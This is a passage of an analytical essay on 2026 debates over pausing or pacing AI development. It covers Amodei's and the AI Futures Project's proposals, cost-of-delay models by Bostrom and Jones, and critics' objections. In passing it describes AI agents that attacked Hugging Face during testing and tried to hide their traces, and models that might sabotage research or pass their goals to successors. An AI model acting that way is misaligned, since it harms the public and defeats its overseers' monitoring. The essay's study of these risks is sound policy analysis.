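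The reassignment of staff is the change most likely to last. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect caution on this scale to cost the company much.

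### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the dangers of racing to superintelligence. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the central proposal as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as part of a deal between all the major powers. Several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade, which Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, contrasted with "just a single year" on the present course.

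Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors and a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. Any outside group could then check a company's safety work, which is much of what Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do. This openness would have prevented METR's problem with redactions. It would also give competitors the information Anthropic was trying to keep from them, so it makes sense only if everyone has already agreed to stop racing.

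The authors doubted that governments would listen, and in August some of them suggested starting with the United States alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* tentative, the product of "the better part of a week". They think the government could require companies to slow down immediately, with almost no preparation. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If they are right, the American lead would shrink by less than the time lost to the slowdown.

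They offer four options and would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. It could, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The ban is meant as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

Under the second option, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for anything else. Safety research is hard to tell from research that makes models more capable, so instead of trying to separate the two, auditors would make sure that companies published nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would therefore be giving the improvements to its competitors.

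The third option is a waiting period like Amodei's, but at least three times as long. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it in their research. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. The option is proposed as an alternative to the rule on computing power, so only one of the two would be adopted.

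They would prefer a direct limit on risk, if someone could make it work. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would require it to stay below a maximum, such as 1% existential risk per month. A company could then advance quickly whenever it had strong evidence that this was safe, and it would benefit from switching to methods that were safer but ten times less efficient.

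The example is very permissive. A risk of 1% a month adds up to more than 11% over a year, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The two figures are not quite comparable, because existential risk also includes outcomes that people survive. The example also requires assessors to produce a reliable monthly figure for a risk on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The authors admit that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it.

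| Domestic proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | What would trigger a tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | Using a new model to improve future ones, for 60–90 days | Congress | A new model that is significantly more capable |
| Amodei: matching safeguards | Training or deploying stronger models | A federal body, if Congress gave it the power | Capabilities that outrun safety and security |
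| AI Futures: temporary pause | Any improvement in frontier models | The US government | None needed, since all improvement stops |
| AI Futures: shares of computing power | Computing power left for other research | The government, with outside auditors | Tests showing that capabilities are rising too fast |
| AI Futures: older models only | Automating research with models less than about nine months old | The government | A decision to lengthen the wait |
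| AI Futures: maximum risk | The existential risk each company creates | The government, using independent assessors | An estimate above the maximum |

Amodei's safeguards rule and the AI Futures Project's maximum-risk rule would both let a company go faster if it could show that its models were safe. The rules based on waiting times and computing power would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, but an auditor could enforce them without deciding how dangerous a model was.

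### Objections from both sides

People who want a halt say that pacing keeps the race going and adds supervisors. Amodei partly concedes this. He defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pressures others to adopt them, but he admits that this works better for the company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race.

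Other critics have gone further and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's fourth rule would slow. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters demanded a ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them. Meanwhile, the practice was spreading. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

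This disagreement is about whether careful work can make superintelligence safe in the time available. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. Mowshowitz fairly complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods can't succeed, slowing down would only delay the disaster. If the methods can succeed but need more time, slowing down might be enough. The plans also work if nobody yet knows which is true, provided that the people in charge would really stop if the evidence turned out badly. Amodei says he would, but in February Anthropic dropped its binding promise to pause.

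Opponents of any slowdown have the opposite complaint. They say Amodei has conceded that AI could be catastrophic, so no limit will ever seem strict enough. His record in 2026 supports their case. In ten months he went from rejecting a substantial slowdown to wanting the government to control the speed of the whole industry, and in June he had already warned that more aggressive regulation might follow. Each change had a reason, but a company planning its next data centre could reasonably wonder what he would want a year later. It is also unclear who would announce that AI had passed "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", as he calls the present period, or how they would know.

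Amodei's proposal includes some protection against open-ended control. The government would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A company with good enough safeguards could keep going, whereas under a moratorium even a model that passed every test would have to wait. But a regulator would still have to judge which safeguards were good enough for systems more capable than any it had seen, and officials who feared the blame for a disaster would have reason to keep blocking models.

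Opponents have the stronger position in Washington for now. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the September essay, and according to Parekh, Washington called it a hoax. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed and that they would need Republican votes to override the veto.

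## The case against a pause

Many opponents of a pause believe AI is dangerous. In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on the idea. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reports that everyone involved thought AI might destroy the world, but that they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

The industry was also divided after Amodei's September 2026 essay. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and some technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Sam Altman supported pacing AI development but said this did not mean stopping. He wanted progress to be fast, though "slower than it otherwise could be".

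Someone can accept a fairly high p(doom) and still oppose a pause because they think it would reduce the danger too little to justify its downsides, or would create new dangers.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Suppose that superintelligence, if it didn't kill everyone, would end all those deaths on the day it arrived. This extreme assumption favours speed.

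If developers build it now, with an extinction risk of r₀, the share of people who can expect to survive is 1 − r₀. If they wait a year, 0.76% of people die first, and the share is (1 − 0.0076) × (1 − r₁), where r₁ is the risk a year later. The two are equal when

r₀ − r₁ = 0.0076 × (1 − r₁).

Counting only people now alive, a year's delay saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, or slightly less if the remaining risk is large. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the delay would have to remove about 3% of that risk, compared with about 14% for someone who puts it at 5%. The median superforecaster's estimate in 2022 was 0.38%, and at that level a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the risk entirely.

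Less extreme assumptions lower the threshold. If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall by half. Slow medical progress makes less difference than one might expect, because even if the cures took 20 years to reach everyone, a year's pause could still delay them by a year. But people who would die before the cures arrived would share the risk of extinction and gain nothing from faster development. A pause might also delay the cures by less than its full length, because clinical trials and shortages of doctors could hold them up anyway, and existing AI could keep helping medical researchers.

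The answer also depends on whether one counts lives or years of life, since most people who die in a given year are old, but including future generations changes it most.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once, and only people now alive count | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI ends all deaths, but a year's pause delays the cures by only three months | 0.19 points |
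| AI gives people who would have died ten more years each, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI ends all deaths at once, but extinction also prevents 100 billion future lives | 0.06 points |

With trillions of future people, the threshold is practically zero, so almost any delay that makes extinction less likely is worthwhile. We can't determine from this arithmetic whether a year of delay would cut the risk by 0.76 points, or by 0.06.

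Delay would also reduce wealth. If AI raised economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, starting a year later would leave people about 7% poorer than they would otherwise have been for as long as the boom lasted. That would be an inconvenience for someone in a rich country, but it may be much worse for someone who can't afford a doctor.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to weigh that wealth against the chance of extinction. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. Society should keep going as long as

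g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000.

At a yearly risk of 2%, the danger costs the equivalent of 12% of consumption and buys only 10% growth, so society should switch the AI off immediately. At 1% it costs 6%, and society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. (Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".)

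In this model, how long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer, and the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

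Jones's richer model treats AI as a single gamble that everyone either survives or doesn't. It also allows for AI halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction at which AI would still be worth using.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
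| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because a very rich person gains almost nothing from being richer. Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth, and someone who expects AI to bring wealth but few cures should be about as cautious as many supporters of a pause.

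In Jones's model, society either uses AI or goes without it, and delaying the decision doesn't reduce the danger. Jones says in the conclusion that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered. The 29% is thus an estimate of when AI is better than no AI at all, and it doesn't address the temporary pause that some people cite it against.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model so that a pause could improve safety. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code, and after the correction a pause was the better choice in some of the cases. Jones has also addressed the missing part, how much to spend on reducing the risk, in a new paper listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025).

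### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, so his 2026 paper in favour of developing it fairly quickly came as a surprise. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette.

The paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching would then increase life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone, x, is below 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

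Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so that 10% progress takes a 20% risk down to 18%. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people who value all future years equally:

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
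| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits make sense when the danger is high and safety improves slowly, because waiting is pointless if AI gets no safer with time, and a short wait is enough if it gets safer quickly. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. For a 50% risk and 1% safety progress, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the recommendation from launching now to waiting 29 years.

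One simplification makes these recommended launches too early. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, which must be 2.5% for people to have 40 years left on average. The real figure is 0.76%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. A year's delay therefore causes more than three times as many deaths in the model as it would in reality. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, using 0.76% in the same equations lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. With a 5% starting risk and the same progress, the equations still favor launching at once.

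In later versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then delay deploying it for a few months to a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for a year, and slowly after that. There would be much less reason to hurry if safety research did not speed up in this way, or if developers could not safely study the finished system.

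Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed a summary of the paper "so we should go for it" (*Import AI 445*, 2026). Bostrom is more careful, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". The analysis counts only people alive today. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom counted future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

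The disclaimer did not reassure the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other. He also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Patients consent to surgery, but Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström would require it from a solid majority of the world's population.

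Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Another commenter said the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view was only one component of a sensible ethics, and that governments in practice care far more about present citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia.

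Bostrom is right about governments, but the surgery comparison still fails because eight billion people would share the operation, and their interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed. Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes should be more willing to gamble. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has good reason to want a longer wait, and isn't obliged to accept the risk for everyone else's sake just because speed is better on average.

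### Pauses that do not end

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in the 2023 forum debate that a temporary AI pause could easily become permanent. His example was Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Barnett acknowledged that some moratoriums do end on time. Biologists soon lifted the one they had placed on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

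An AI pause might be unusually hard to lift. If people fear that an AI could hide its intentions, no ordinary test can prove it safe, and a government that had promised to wait for proof could wait for decades. The risk of a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended would be another reason to extend it. Bostrom adds that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they and their successors can always wait a little longer, although competition would probably keep the pause from lasting indefinitely.

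Open-ended proposals, such as the 2025 statement and MIRI's draft treaty, are more likely to become permanent than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Bostrom counts a permanent ban as a disaster, because everyone now alive would die of something that superintelligence might have cured. On that view, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points would do more harm than good if it had a 10% chance of never ending. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would consider a permanent ban far less bad than extinction, because people living under a ban could still have descendants.

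### Who would enforce it

Nora Belrose, then at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open AI models, made the main case against a pause in the forum debate. Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a global pause is very unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

Barnett argued that enforcement would have to keep growing because the price of computing power has tended to halve every two to three years and training methods keep getting more efficient. Every year, more people could afford to build something dangerous, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting several decades would probably either fail or require a worldwide police state. The monitoring and the bans on research in MIRI's draft treaty are some evidence for this.

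But a pause of a year or two would need nothing like that, because only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do it in enormous buildings. The tyranny objection is therefore serious for a decades-long ban but weak for a short pause, unless the pause becomes a long one. Unrestricted development could also lead to tyranny, and Scher and colleagues consider that the larger danger.

Belrose also asks people to judge the pause that governments would introduce instead of the one campaigners would design. She expects it to cover some Western countries but not countries such as China. She predicts that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories abroad, illegal laboratories would rent foreign computers, and safety researchers would need official permission for their experiments. She also expects the decision to lift the pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection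 to the state of the research. Bostrom worries that governments would exempt national security, and that AI development would then continue in secret under the military.

One critic told Belrose that a pause was only a stop-gap, to allow time for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap didn't mean supporters could assume it would lead to a global agreement. Another critic, commenting on her essay, objected to her claim that supporters of a pause bore the burden of proof. The critic wrote that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a significant chance removes the burden. That seems right as a reason to act, but it doesn't show that a pause is the best response.

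A fairer objection is that Belrose compared a badly run pause with a fairly well-run race. In 2023 she thought alignment research was "doing pretty well" and that AI would by default improve gradually enough for researchers to correct mistakes. Realistic pauses have serious faults, but after the attack on Hugging Face and Pachocki's warning, continuing without one looks worse than it did then.

### Open models and new firms

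Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users, add filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have copies. A law that required developers to detect misuse or recall a dangerous model would therefore effectively ban the open models it covered, even if it contained no explicit ban.

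Safety requirements are harder on new firms because outside evaluators, security teams and government tests cost much the same however many customers a company has. Anthropic can move more than 100 people to safety work, which may be more than a start-up's entire staff. David Sacks complained in October 2025 that state regulation was damaging start-ups, and he blamed Anthropic for much of it. He was talking about state laws, but a pause would raise the same concern.

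Whether a pause would protect the leading companies depends on where governments set the limit. The limit in the 2023 letter would have made OpenAI wait while its competitors caught up with GPT-4. MIRI's much lower limit would protect the leading companies, because they could keep the stronger models they already had and would never face a new competitor.

Among the milder plans, the AI Futures Project's rule that firms use most of their computing power to serve customers would be especially hard on newcomers, because a firm could not comply until it had released its first model. Regulators could exempt small firms until they approached the frontier, but a firm trying to overtake the leaders would lose the exemption just when it needed it.

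Open models are harder to accommodate under a pause. They let outside researchers study a system without asking its developer's permission, and they stop a few companies from controlling who may use AI. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which would be a strong reason not to release one that could help someone kill millions of people. The objection is therefore strongest against limits on models far less dangerous than that, because the public would lose the benefits of openness and gain little safety.

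## The case that the warnings are unfounded or self-serving

Other critics, unlike Bostrom, reject the warnings themselves. Some think superintelligence will not arrive in the way that people warning about it assume. Others suspect the companies of frightening people for profit, or complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. A critic can hold any of these views without the others. Dave Karpf, for example, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him shaping the rules.

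### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to the extinction scenario. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human direction. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs", not that it is minor.

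They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what it changes outside. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations decide whether to use them and then slowly rearrange their work. Each stage can only go so fast, and faster invention does not remove the limits on the later stages.

The limits are tightest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar feedback loop, because developers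 couldn't let early versions crash freely.

An AI system would need power to take over the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They think people and organisations will decide how much power AI gets, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It adds that the organisations that would use AI to build better AI are the AI companies themselves, which are skilled, lightly regulated and eager, and that cautious hospitals do nothing to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor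 expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, but the AI Futures Project points out that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

The two sides disagree most about whether AI has to spread through society before it can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's risks, like its benefits, came mainly from using it rather than developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were a counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing them.

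### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and evaluating a model. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. Another of their essays, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), notes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

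These are large concessions, because slow adoption was a main reason to expect enough time to react. Slow adoption still describes the economy fairly well. At the time of the essay on government intervention, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But slow adoption offers little protection against a system that can do harm before anyone adopts it.

Kapoor and Narayanan kept the rest of their position. They regard the summer's attacks as mainly a security failure. They also think the attacks support what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still survivable. The agents were "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reaction was fierce.

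The attacks are weaker evidence than that suggests. People notice the agents that hide badly, so the known incidents would look much the same whether or not a more capable agent could escape notice. The incidents do show that the world got at least one warning before a disaster, which some extinction scenarios leave out.

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and would improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI. They prefer this to restricting models because freely available models are only months behind the best, so a restriction would work for only a few months. They also ask people who want extraordinary restrictions to say where those would end. Encryption later became the basis of online banking,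 but in the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a dangerous export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

Resilience makes sense for attacks that leave most of society working, but it would not help much against the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which nobody survives. Kapoor and Narayanan can disregard that disaster only if they are right that it won't happen.

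In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one produced by recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect AI research to become fully automatic just because AI can do each task in it. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet the companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. People do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks, so they remain in a position to supervise.

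In a September post, Narayanan called a closed loop with no people in it a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than limits on computing power. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent the same loop. Both want governments to regulate it, although Narayanan doubts that it would lead to superintelligence even if a company achieved it, and Amodei fears that it might.

### Newport's reply and the missing details

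Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, responded within a day or so to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he tries to say exactly what everyone is afraid of. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that describes its goal and situation to a language model, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble.

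Newport thinks four things set the agents behind the summer's attacks apart: hacking tools, a language model without its usual safeguards, few or no limits on the commands they would carry out, and long periods without supervision. He wants companies to stop building this kind of agent, and thinks stopping would have almost no effect on their projected revenue. He thinks language models' abilities are too uneven and limited for agents built on them to become superintelligent on their own.

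This is a useful account of the attacks, but it doesn't answer Hubinger. Newport guesses that Hubinger was "likely referring" to the agents of that summer, but Hubinger's post was about superintelligence and the next ten years. Newport offers an opinion shared by "many computer scientists" on whether superintelligence is possible, but little argument for it. His title also presents a warning as a threat, and he writes that the employees declared they had "no interest in stopping", a claim that appears in neither of the posts he quotes.

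Newport rejects the extinction scenario, but he still wants a halt to one line of development and suggests that Congress might step in. A halt could hurt the companies more than he thinks, since working alone for longer is one of the main ways their products have improved.

Other critics complained that Jacob Coxon's resignation thread lacked details. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, calls it vague, "with no proof". Coxon named no project that a regulator could shut down and released no emails showing that managers had ignored a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he was not really blowing the whistle on either company. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects more generally that a risk assessment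 has to name a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is, and that "AI" is too vague a term to count as a hazard.

This complaint is right about the lack of evidence of misconduct, and Coxon hardly disputes it. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. But no leaked email could show whether a future superintelligence would kill people. The argument for how it could has been in print for years, most fully in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and critics can attack it there, as Kraus and Alexander did. Forlini also writes that Coxon suggested no new legislation, although Coxon's thread did mention a temporary ban.

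### The record of 2026

The sceptics' biggest difficulty is how quickly AI has improved. The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with them but thinks they should face the evidence, which he sets out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). One measure of progress is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 a year, and about every three to four months since 2024, which multiplies it by about 8 to 16 a year.

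In 2026, AI systems also found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is some evidence of the feedback loop that Narayanan treats as the exception to his framework.

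Forecasters who expected slower progress have done badly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This suggests that their 0.38% estimate for extinction assumed slower progress than has occurred, though the mistake about mathematics doesn't show that the extinction estimate was also wrong. The 2026 panel's experts thought catastrophe far more likely if progress was rapid.

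The record refutes anyone who said that AI would never do these things, but Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say that. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told the new converts that they might have misunderstood the thesis, because it didn't depend on one weak product. One strong product doesn't refute it either. A capability that changes the world before institutions can respond would count against it, and hacking is the clearest example so far.

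Williams still doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform everything at once. He thinks the good sceptical arguments show, at most, that worried people are wrong about speed and scale. He considers none of these arguments decisive, so he wants governments to allow for the possibility that the worried people are right.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Benthall points out that the September warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was one of them, and Karpf says it was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products.

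The other suspicion is regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves. Karpf makes this case against Amodei. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but is "not worried enough to delay going public" and has offered proposals that "all benefit Anthropic". The government would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so competitors would have to do most of the adjusting. Karpf expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they ever get in Anthropic's way.

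Karpf's best example is the pay of the embedded evaluators. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who worked beside those employees for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply to join them. If the evaluators earned the same, he thinks the money would come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively.

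Amodei's November proposals fit this account less well than his September ones because they allow stricter state laws and lawsuits. Anthropic could still gain from them overall.

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that regulatory capture is a poor explanation for demands to stop AI development altogether. A firm that wants protection asks for rules its rivals can't afford, but a real pause would also stop that firm from selling anything better. This argument defends Coxon and the campaigners more than it defends Amodei, who opposes a pause. A pause could still help the leading companies if its limit were low enough to keep newcomers out.

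Coxon is also the hardest person to fit into the advertising story. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and Axios reports that Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he is not completely disinterested, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives is unlikely to raise their value.

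On 18 November 2026, Anthropic was criticised from the opposite side of the debate, in a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement was organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. The Next Web reported the accusation that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

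The signatories included Max Tegmark, whose institute wants superintelligence prohibited, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Williams lists among the sceptics. Some were accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They could all sign the same text because Anthropic's conduct is hard to reconcile with its warnings, whether or not the warnings are true. The company looks insincere to people who think the danger is invented and reckless to people who think it is real. Amodei's argument for a "Race to the Top" would make the conduct consistent with the warnings, though not necessarily wise.

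### What a motive can prove

A speaker's interests affect how much evidence their warning provides. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. If its developer would issue a warning 80% of the time whether or not the system was dangerous, the warning should not change the reader's estimate. Now suppose the warning comes from someone who would give it 80% of the time if the system was dangerous but only 20% of the time if it was safe. The odds of danger then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability rises to about 31%.

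A warning doesn't make danger less likely, even when it is self-interested. At worst it is worthless as evidence, and the reader has to judge the danger from other evidence, such as experiments, incidents and arguments that anyone can check. If Anthropic profits from fear, that is a good reason to ignore its alarming language, but not a reason to think its models are safe.

People on the other side have motives too. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Ordinary readers also have a reason to reject the warnings, since most people don't want to be told that they may die soon. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people "would like it to be true", and its author admits to wanting that as well. But readers' wish to believe the essay is no better an argument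 against it than the share sale is against Hubinger.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of large language models, answered the 2023 pause letter in a joint statement with two other researchers. They said the letter contained "fearmongering and AI hype" and steered discussion towards imagined digital minds. They wrote that the real harms follow from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, also thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

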